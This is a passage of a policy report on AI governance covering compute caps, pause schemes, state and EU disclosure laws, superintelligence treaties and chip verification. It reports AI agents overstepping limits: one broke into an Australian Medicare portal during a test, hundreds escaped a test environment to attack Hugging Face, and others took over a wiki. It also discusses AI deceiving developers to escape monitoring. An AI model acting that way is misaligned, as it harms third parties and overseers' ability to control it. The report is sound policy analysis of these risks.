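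Biden's order is no longer in force. A later order from President Trump sets up a voluntary scheme and leaves the compute figure to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. State laws in California, New York and Illinois still use the 10^26 figure. The EU threshold also remains in place, and the European Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date it would begin enforcing the duties with fines.

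| Training compute | Example of a run that reaches it | Rule | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 1 billion parameters, 170 billion tokens | Miotti's draft treaty | The developer must prove its safeguards |
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 billion parameters, 2.1 trillion tokens | Miotti's draft treaty | Ban |
| 10^25 FLOP | 280 billion parameters, 6 trillion tokens | EU AI Act | Notification and extra safety duties |
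| 10^26 FLOP | 1 trillion parameters, 17 trillion tokens | Biden's order (rescinded) | Reports to the government |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1 trillion parameters, 17 trillion tokens | California, New York and Illinois laws | Disclosure and incident reports |

A company can cross any of the legal thresholds if it completes the required paperwork. Mondaq reported in July 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 FLOP, but cited forecasts of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The requirements make development more visible but give companies little reason to delay training their next models.

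### Limits on yearly growth

OpenAI had itself raised the idea of a limit that rises over time. The Future of Life Institute letter quotes OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced projects might one day agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models".

One version, proposed in 2023, would let the largest training run grow by a fifth of an order of magnitude a year, or about 58%. Starting from 10^24 FLOP in 2022, the ceiling in year *Y* would be

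10^(24 + 0.2 × (*Y* − 2022)) FLOP.

Frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year. Under this ceiling, a run the size of GPT-4's would have had to wait until 2029, and one the size of Grok 4's until 2036. Supporters compared the idea to the 2°C climate target, which gave governments and companies a shared number to measure themselves against before they had agreed on enforcement. They chose a rate slightly above the pace at which chips improve, traditionally 41% a year, or a doubling every two years, to keep unused computing power from accumulating.

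The proposed cap started far below GPT-4, so it would have barred every other developer for six years from matching a model that OpenAI already had. A cap that started at the level of the best existing model would have been easier to win support for, but would have allowed larger models sooner.

A government could instead slow the growth of computing power by limiting how many AI chips manufacturers make each year. Sastry and colleagues expect that prices would rise, hurting universities and small firms most, that chipmakers would fight the quota, and that investment in new factories would fall. Alternatively, a government could buy a large reserve of computing power and release it at the pace it wanted.

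### Pausing when a test finds danger

Training compute is only an indirect measure of how dangerous a model is. Alaga and Schuett, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), wanted developers to stop only when tests found a dangerous ability, such as designing biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it, stop building or releasing similar models, and hold back related research. Other developers would learn of the result and do the same. During the pause, the first developer would contain the model, find out why it had failed and add safeguards. Work would resume once the model met a safety standard, possibly stricter than the one it had failed.

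The loosest version of the scheme relies on companies publishing their test results and on the public pressing them to stop. Companies could also sign a contract with penalties, or make pausing a condition of membership in their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Or they could all hire the same auditor, who would test every model and alert everyone when one failed. In the strictest version, the law requires the tests and a regulator decides when work may resume. Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor particularly promising because it would do much of what a law could, and companies might accept it.

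In a survey of 51 experts, 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But nobody had defined how dangerous a capability had to be to justify a pause, or which models counted as similar. An agreement among competitors to stop work might also break antitrust law. A company could decide that paying the penalty was cheaper than pausing, and one that ran its own tests could design them to be easy to pass. A company that was behind might even want to trigger a pause to catch up.

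Every rival also learns from an alarm how far the leader has progressed. In the 2013 race model, this knowledge could make a close race more dangerous. A voluntary scheme might reveal the leader's progress without producing a pause, which is another reason to prefer an auditor or regulator who can enforce the pause on the other developers.

### How algorithmic progress erodes a cap

A fixed cap in FLOP allows more capable models as training methods improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 would achieve as much as 2.3×10^25 FLOP did in late 2023, slightly more than GPT-4 took. Miotti's cap would have kept developers from training models as capable as GPT-4 for about three years, or about 16 months if methods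 improved tenfold a year.

Miotti expected this, and the treaty provides for a yearly conference to review the cap. But to keep ability at the level of late 2023, the reviewers would have had to cut the cap to about 4.4×10^22 FLOP by late 2026. All eight small models on the Commission's list used more compute than that in training. At the rental price above, a run at the lower cap costs about $230,000, compared with $5.2 million for one of 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors would eventually have to monitor start-ups and university laboratories as well as the few large companies they started with.

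Sastry and colleagues reply that better methods help the leaders too. As long as extra compute keeps improving models, the most capable ones will still come from a few developers with enormous data centres, whom governments can still regulate. This is a good defence of rules that move with the frontier but a weaker one of a fixed cap, because a cap stops the leaders from using their extra compute and lets everyone else catch up.

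Even an eroding cap still slows growth in effective compute. With compute growing fivefold a year and methods improving 2.8-fold, effective compute grows about 14-fold. A fixed cap would leave only the 2.8-fold growth from better methods. Measured in orders of magnitude, growth would continue at about 39% of its former speed, or 57% under the 58% yearly limit. The slowdown might be greater because researchers need compute to find better methods. It might be smaller if the cap pushed more of them to look for savings, although Sastry and colleagues think the incentive to do so is already very strong.

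### What happens when a limit ends

A limit can also create an overhang, a stock of unused chips and knowledge that allows a sudden jump when the limit ends. If companies kept buying chips at the old pace during a pause, the largest possible training run would still grow fivefold a year. It would be 2.2 times as large after six months and 125 times as large after three years, and improvements in methods would multiply the three-year jump by another 23. Society would then get the resulting models all at once, instead of in stages with time to learn from each.

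Chips and knowledge accumulated during a pause could allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. The pause that the signatories wanted in 2023 was too short for this to matter much. For a longer pause, the obvious remedy is to raise the limit in steps instead of lifting it overnight. Companies would also buy fewer chips if they could not use them for larger models, although customer demand would sustain some orders. A quota on chip production would limit the hardware buildup more directly, but it would not stop knowledge from accumulating.

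A developer that broke the rules could still use the whole stock of compute at once. Some supporters of a limit accept that risk because they think stopping such a developer would be easier than working out in a hurry how to make superintelligence safe.

### Abilities that a training cap misses

Running a trained model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. A developer that used as much compute to run a model as to train it could therefore process three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. For the model with a trillion parameters, that is 51 trillion tokens. A company at the cap could use them for longer chains of reasoning or for thousands of copies working together, and neither would count towards a limit on training.

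Some dangerous systems also need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. In another case that Sastry and colleagues describe, researchers spent $200 and used a single chip to strip the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had published.

A training cap still limits the quality of the model that does the reasoning, and a chip quota would restrict how much reasoning a company could run. Some of the proposals from July and August 2026 also cap research compute. But limits on computing power cannot cover every small model. For biology in particular, regulators would need other tools, such as controls on who can order synthetic DNA.

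### Concentrated power and lost benefits

Sastry and colleagues worry about who would enforce a cap. They write that a single international AI project could be among the most radical expansions of the power of international organisations in history, and that at worst an oppressive government might take it over. Less extreme risks are that large companies could influence a regulator to serve their own interests, or that officials with a veto over training runs could block useful work. They recommend restricting the rules to industrial-scale computing and giving companies the right to challenge decisions in court.

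Miotti answers that a few unelected company leaders already hold this power. That supports public control, but not necessarily a consortium with a monopoly. Much of the danger comes from MAGIC's exemption from the cap, since nobody could use larger models to dominate others if nobody were allowed to train them. But removing the exemption would leave safety researchers with no advanced models to study.

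The last objection is that a cap delays the benefits of larger models. Miotti says the vast majority of AI development, including work on cancer detection, needs far less than 10^24 FLOP. That was reasonable for specialised systems in 2023, but it soon stopped being true of general-purpose models. One of the Commission's small models, with only a billion parameters, used two-thirds of 10^24 FLOP, and Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26.

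The signatories of the 2023 letter thought that society could enjoy a long "AI summer" with the systems it already had. A pause would then delay most of the benefits of stronger systems rather than prevent them, though they would come too late for patients who needed a drug in the meantime. How much people would lose under a cap depends heavily on where it is set. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would have ruled out GPT-4 itself, while one just above GPT-4 would have held back only its successors.

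## 2024–2026: disclosure rules for frontier developers

The compute thresholds of 2023 and 2024 made developers report large training runs but did not block them. California's legislature tried to go further in 2024 by passing SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and banned the release of some dangerous models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, after eight of the state's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening, according to Pho (2026) in the Mission Local news article *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Lawmakers then turned to disclosure, which people on both sides of the SB 1047 fight could accept.

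### Four proposals after the veto

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, disagreed about SB 1047. But they agreed that the public knew too little about AI to decide whether to regulate it, because the leading companies now rarely published their research. In *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (October 2024), they proposed four measures that companies could adopt voluntarily or governments could require.

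- **Capability notices.** A developer would tell the public when it first saw a major new capability in a model, as defined in its own safety plan. It would reveal that the capability existed but not how it got there. It could report through the federal AI Safety Institute, which could withhold its name.
- **Training goals.** Developers would publish the principles they train their models to follow, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did. Users could then tell intended behaviour from mistakes.
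- **Safety cases.** A safety case is a developer's argument that a model will pursue its intended goals, or at least will not cause a catastrophe. Developers would publish these even for internal models, with trade secrets removed, and no regulator would have to approve them.
- **Whistleblower protection.** The law would protect employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks, using the wording of SB 1047 as a starting point.

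Capability notices matter most for a race because they would show, before any product came out, how far the frontier had moved. But if the institute withheld names, rivals would learn that a developer had reached a milestone but not who was holding back.

### The case against building AGI in secret

Kokotajlo made a fuller argument in April 2025 in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guesses that companies typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to stay silent for longer, because they would fear a public backlash, rivals speeding up and a government shutdown. Meanwhile, he expects them to use the system to automate their research and build stronger systems.

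Only a few dozen people would then check whether the AI was trustworthy. Company leaders and a few officials around the US president would decide which warnings to take seriously, and they would consult few outside experts because any of them might leak. Kokotajlo expects the company to tell the president early, since a president who already backed the project would see a whistleblower as a traitor.

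He calls this unsafe because some flaws lead an AI to hide them from its makers. If a highly capable system already has broad access, one such flaw could be catastrophic, and a small group in a hurry is likely to miss it. He calls it unethical because, even if the AI worked as intended, the same few people would hold unprecedented power. They might be tempted to use it, for example to avoid a trial over their earlier reckless decisions.

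Kokotajlo used to think that openness would speed up the race. He now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what American companies have built. He notes that Stalin learned of the Manhattan Project while it was still hidden from Congress. In terms of the 2013 race model, he thinks rivals already know roughly where they stand, so secrecy mainly keeps information from the public.

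Kokotajlo wants AI companies' chief executives to promise not to train AGI in secret, but he does not want companies to publish model weights. Once models reached agreed test scores, each company would keep a public table of its best internal results. It would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally, publish a safety case, and let employees criticise that case publicly without clearance. Kokotajlo estimates that this would apply 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to examining safety, though he is less confident in these policies than in his account of the danger.

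### Objections to revealing internal models

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post doubted that American companies spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Companies could therefore learn a lot from their rivals' disclosures. Internal results would show them which research works and help them raise money, and access to the rivals' models would let them train their own models on the outputs.

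In reply, another commenter pointed out that a rule would bind every company, so what matters is whether a closer race would make companies spend less on safety. The commenter added that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is happening, but outsiders can dismiss it as hype until a credible source confirms it.

The exchange also raised the possibility that a disclosure rule would mostly move information from careful companies to reckless ones, if the most careful developers also keep their secrets best. One participant estimated a 2 to 20% chance that public pressure would do more harm than good to safety spending.

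The objection that disclosure speeds up rivals is much stronger against giving researchers access to models than against publishing test scores or safety cases. Rivals can learn from a score that a capability is possible, but with a working model they can also learn how to achieve it. A government could first require developers to publish scores and safety cases, and allow only vetted researchers to access the models.

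Access also creates a risk of misuse. Supporters argued that companies could filter requests automatically, and that misuse by 10,000 researchers would be easier to control than misuse by the public. One suggested having human reviewers read about 0.1% of the conversations.

Another commenter argued that publicity would not spread power, because nobody has a reliable way to combine the wishes of millions of people and a government could take over any process for doing so. Kokotajlo concedes part of this. Under his plan, the same small group would still make the decisions, but more people could see and criticise them.

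### Anthropic's narrower framework

In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025), Anthropic proposed a disclosure law that would cover only the largest developers, for instance those with about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending. Each would publish a plan for assessing and reducing severe risks, including models helping with weapons of mass destruction or causing harm by acting on their own, and certify that it was following the plan. With each model release, it would also publish a system card summarising the tests, their results and the safeguards.

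Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower laws would cover an employee who exposed the lie. Several leading companies already published such plans, and Anthropic argued that a law would keep them from withdrawing the plans as their models became more powerful.

However, a company would publish the system card only when it released the model. It could use a powerful model internally for months before then without telling the public what the model could do. Kokotajlo worries most about this period.

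### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

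| Information | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risk | The public | Reviewed yearly, with major changes explained within 30 days |
| Summary of risk tests on a new model | The public | At or before release |
| Summary of risks from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses |
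| Critical safety incident | The same office, in confidence | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Incident that puts lives in imminent danger | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovery |

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Critical safety incidents include harm from such a risk, as well as loss of control of a model or theft of its weights if someone is hurt. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

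Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, less than any large developer earns in a day.

The legislature weakened SB 53 before passing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes. Lawmakers removed the independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections. They limited several kinds of reportable incident to cases that cause actual harm. They also removed risk assessments of internal models from the public reports and made the summaries confidential.

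SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, as Kokotajlo and Ball wanted, but does not require developers to publish their training goals or announce a new capability when they first find it. The public risk summaries it requires resemble safety cases but cover only models that a company is releasing.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. It covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers must register, publish a safety framework and send quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. They must ordinarily report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation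 and $3 million for later ones.

New York also has more capacity to check what companies submit. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law, and that a research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate AI systems and help review the frameworks.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It imposes similar disclosure duties and is the first American law to require outside safety auditors. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that the yearly audits of large developers begin in 2028. Nobody can yet judge how well they work. A federal law could override all three state laws.

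The EU's AI Act covers more developers than the state laws do. Companies that put general-purpose models on the European market must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform businesses that build on their models and publish a summary of the training data. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations or learning that it will. Developers above the threshold must also test and secure the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents without undue delay.

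Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in revenue, the maximum is €300 million, far above any single penalty under the California or New York law. Under the EU rules, a regulator can also learn of a large model before its release, but rivals do not learn from the notification how carefully its developer is working.

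### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website during an internal test. The agent used an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and OpenAI had asked it to research spending on medicines. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

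OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed a public mailbox that Services Australia, the agency running the portal, uses for security tips. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September.

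Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that 84 days passed between the breach and the email. OpenAI documented the incident after about 55 days and sent the email 29 days later. It said it spent those 29 days checking the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A 72-hour deadline could have removed most of the 29 days but none of the first 55. A company can shorten that first period only by monitoring its agents while they work.

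SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report the breach, since nobody was hurt and the published accounts do not describe the agent deceiving OpenAI. Even if the law had covered the breach, OpenAI would have had 15 days, until 27 August, to report it confidentially to California. The law lets state officials pass reports to other American authorities but does not require anyone to warn a foreign victim.

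There was also a delay within Australia's government. Services Australia first rated the incident as low impact, and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email. A shorter reporting deadline for companies helps little if staff check the inbox for those reports once a day.

### Incidents that disclosure rules missed

Other incidents besides the Medicare case also fell outside SB 53. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI announced the breach, but according to Pho, California said the breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Mission Local also found that the law did not cover break-ins by agents from Anthropic and Meta.

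California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. The two counts may be based on different definitions, but the difference suggests that voluntary reports gave the public an incomplete picture.

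No court has ruled on California's suit against OpenAI. OpenAI said it was being singled out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Outsiders exposed another case when they read the edit history of a German software wiki and found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents. The wiki had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then admitted it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI published the rules on 16 September with six incident reports. None covered the Medicare breach, perhaps because cases affecting third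 parties go through a slower process.

These cases became known because the agents left traces on other people's computers. A model that only helps with research inside its developer's network may leave no such traces, so outsiders are least likely to discover this use, which matters most for recursive self-improvement.

A deadline that starts at discovery can also reward a company for not looking for breaches. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it searched its old records, and a company that never searched would have had nothing to report. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. Requiring monitoring would close more of the gap than a shorter deadline.

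### When the paperwork has little substance

California lets each large developer write its own safety framework and can fine the developer for breaking the promises in it. A company that promises little is therefore safer from fines than one that sets itself strict limits. The law requires a company to explain major changes to its framework publicly, so it cannot weaken the framework unnoticed, but it can write a vague one from the start.

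Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions", but that controlling catastrophic risk requires verified compliance. Illinois's auditors could partly fix this by checking whether companies do what they say, though they would help less if a company had promised too little.

The laws mostly turn existing industry practice into a legal duty. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, finds that the modest bills passed while the most demanding ones failed. The legal duty still stops a company from dropping the practice when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic had argued, but it does little to improve the practice of companies that already published frameworks.

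More of the information is also going only to governments. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that reviewed 13 organisations' public reporting, found that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure. A good reason for confidentiality is that a report on a security flaw can help attackers. But under SB 53, the public will get only a yearly summary of incidents, starting in 2027, with the companies' names removed.

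One defence of SB 53 is that it is meant to produce evidence for later laws. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call the law a critical first step. They want California to build up independent evaluation, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that does AI research by itself. Ball advised on the report and has since joined OpenAI.

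### Whether disclosure can ease a race

The state laws give a company in an assurance game little reason to believe that its rivals are holding back. The company can read a rival's framework and its test results for released models, but summaries of the risks from internal models go to state officials, who must keep them confidential. Those summaries also don't describe how fast the rival is developing its next model.

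In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if safety research advances at half of full speed, Kokotajlo's gap of three to nine months would give a firm that secretly sped up a lead worth 1.5 to 4.5 months of full-speed work. Prompt capability notices that name the company could shrink this lead, as could the embedded evaluators that company leaders proposed later in 2026. The current laws leave the lead almost unchanged because the public reports arrive at release.

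Announcing capabilities sooner could also make the race worse. A notice that a company had automated most of its research might spur its rivals as Sputnik spurred the Americans. Kokotajlo replies that everyone is already going as fast as possible. That is plausible for companies with plenty of money and chips, but less so for governments or investors that have not yet decided how much to spend. An announcement would be safer if it came with evidence that the company was pausing to study the new capability, and if rivals could respond by slowing down too.

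Disclosure can also change the payoffs by making a company bear more of the harm it causes. In the worked example with a prize of 10, if lawsuits and lost customers raised the harm a company bears from 1 to more than 2, the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game. California is suing to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company far more than a $1 million penalty. Disclosure may therefore slow companies more through lawsuits than by reassuring their rivals, but so far there is only one such suit, and no court has ruled on it.

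In September 2026, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the California, New York and Illinois disclosure laws, went beyond disclosure and asked the leading companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework with independent verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the three lawmakers expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

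## 2025: treaties to stop short of superintelligence and how to check compliance

The disclosure laws let developers train models of any size, as long as they report on them. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, released a statement calling for a much stricter measure, a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would have no fixed end date. It would last until both most scientists agreed that developers could build such a system safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported building it.

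The signatories came from across American politics. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) names Steve Bannon, a former aide to President Trump, and Britain's Prince Harry. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates. The statement had more than 50,000 signatures when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it, and the Future of Life Institute later counted 134,015.

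### What Americans told the pollsters

The institute released a poll alongside the statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October. Its margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks. They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks.

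The pollsters then asked how development of such AI should proceed. About 30% said nobody should ever develop it, and about 34% said development should wait until someone had confirmed that it would be safe and controllable. The institute highlighted the combined 64% in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Another 16% wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

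The poll does not support the statement by Max Tegmark, the institute's president, that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. Only 5% chose the fastest option, but the other 95% includes about 11% who would leave development to normal business, as well as people with no clear view. Respondents could also back several policies at once. An immediate pause until AI is proven safe had 64% support, but more people supported regulating AI like software.

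In March 2026, a campaign poll of 1,004 likely voters, published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), found that 69% supported a conditional ban. That result does not show whether people would accept what a ban requires, such as foreign inspectors in American data centres.

### A treaty with a low ceiling

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of superintelligence, worked out what enforcing such a ban would involve. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), contains the full text of a possible treaty led by the United States and China.

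| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training for a model that predates the treaty | Ban |

A developer would submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the compute for a training run in the monitored range. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only training methods from an approved list. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

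The MIRI draft sets its main ban at the same limit Miotti proposed in 2023. Miotti would also have banned the use of existing models above that limit, but the draft lets people keep using them. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 such models, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. The draft also avoids the flaw in Miotti's definition of a FLOP by counting lower-precision operations in full.

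Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they say nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training compute instead. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same compute. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the compute the ban allows, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times the limit.

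The draft limits chips as well as training runs. Anyone with AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters, would update the register every 90 days, and would give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Companies would still own their chips and could use them to run existing models.

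Research limits would cover work that makes general-purpose training much more efficient, lets developers train outside monitored sites, or improves AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as diagnosing diseases or discovering drugs, could continue. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development.

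### Inspections, penalties and the costs of the treaty

If one country suspects another of cheating, the accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Inspectors can then demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours. Penalties start with closer monitoring, sanctions and the surrender of chips. As a last resort, the draft allows "protective actions", including sabotage by hackers, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Countries that never signed could also face these actions. A country that wants to leave must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

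The United States and China would initially be the only members of the treaty's governing council, and both would have to approve every surprise inspection. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory. To compensate, the draft would give both countries all the monitoring data and rely on their intelligence agencies to watch each other. These measures may be enough to expose a violation, but they would not give inspectors access if a country refused.

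Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks. The world would lose some benefits of stronger AI, perhaps for decades, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Governments would also gain powers over computing and research that an authoritarian could abuse.

On that last point, Scher and colleagues reply that the current race is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They suggest limiting the new powers by defining them narrowly and sharing control among several countries. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is far away, people would live under the new surveillance for decades and gain much less from it.

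### Aguirre's two caps

Most treaty proposals limit only training compute. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would also limit how fast a finished system runs. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposes capping the total computation behind any output of an AI model at 10^27 FLOP, and the speed at which a system produces its outputs at 10^20 FLOP per second. He published the plan in March, seven months before the institute he directs launched the superintelligence statement.

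The total cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's and about twice what Grok 4 took, so it would not have stopped any known model. But it counts more kinds of computation. Under the essay's *Appendixes*, a developer must add up the compute for preparing data, training and running the model. The total for a small model trained on a larger one's outputs includes the larger model's total, which the European Commission leaves out.

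When an AI builds on its own earlier outputs, the computation used to produce them also counts toward the cap of 10^27 FLOP, until a person significantly changes the input. A system working alone at the maximum speed would reach the cap in about 116 days, even if training it had used no computation. This would limit how long AI systems could keep improving themselves without human involvement.

The speed cap is loose by comparison. It equals the peak output of about 100,000 H100s. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 2×10^12 operations per token, so a connected system at the cap could produce 50 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies of the model to work together at 50 tokens a second each.

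Aguirre thinks his caps could prevent a runaway to superintelligence but probably wouldn't prevent AGI. For AGI he relies on licensing and strict legal liability, under which a company pays for any harm its system causes, even if the company was not careless. The strictest liability would apply to systems that combine high ability, broad scope and independence from human supervision. He accepts that faster chips and better training methods would make the caps harder to maintain, and that people would object to the surveillance.

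### Following chips from the factory to the data centre

Both plans rely on governments knowing where AI chips are and what they are being used for. Inspectors would start at the factory, recording processors and memory as they left the production line, then follow them through packaging and server assembly to a declared data centre. Only two or three plants make most AI processors, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory they need. Tracking chips would be harder in China, which is building its own supply chain.

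Owners of chips already in use would declare them, and officials would check the declarations against several years of sales records. If a company had bought 5,000 chips and declared 3,000, investigators would look for the rest. But sales records miss smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Satellites and electricity data can reveal large sites that nobody declared. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling. A site of that size usually has its own substation and gives off a lot of heat. Aluminium smelters also use a lot of power, so inspectors might have to visit them to check that they are not disguised data centres.

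Once inside a data centre, inspectors can count the chips, install cameras and measure power use and network traffic. They also need to distinguish training a model from running one (inference). With current methods, chips exchange far more data during training, so slower cables between servers can hinder training without disrupting ordinary service. Inspectors can also rerun a sample of an operator's declared work and check whether the results match.

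Devices built into the chips could do some of this remotely. Aguirre describes chips that carry a secret digital key and reply to signed messages from a station at a known location. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the station. Another device would let a chip perform only a fixed amount of computation before it needed a new permit, so a regulator could switch the chip off by refusing the permit.

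People who work on a secret project can reveal what instruments miss. The MIRI draft protects whistleblowers and their families from retaliation, offers them asylum and cancels any contract that forbids them to report violations. Scher and colleagues expect people to come forward, because governments would probably sign such a treaty only if fear of superintelligence were already widespread. Whistleblowing is less certain in a country where informers risk prison or worse before they can leave.

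### What works in 2026 and what is still research

| Method | State of development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records, satellite images and power data | Available | Miss smuggled chips or small sites |
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Routine at nuclear sites | Need access to the data centre |
| Whistleblower protection | Exists in some national and state laws | No international scheme for AI |
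| Rerunning samples of declared work | Prototypes | Not yet accurate enough |
| Tamper-resistant location and usage controls in AI chips | Research | Existing chips may not resist a government |

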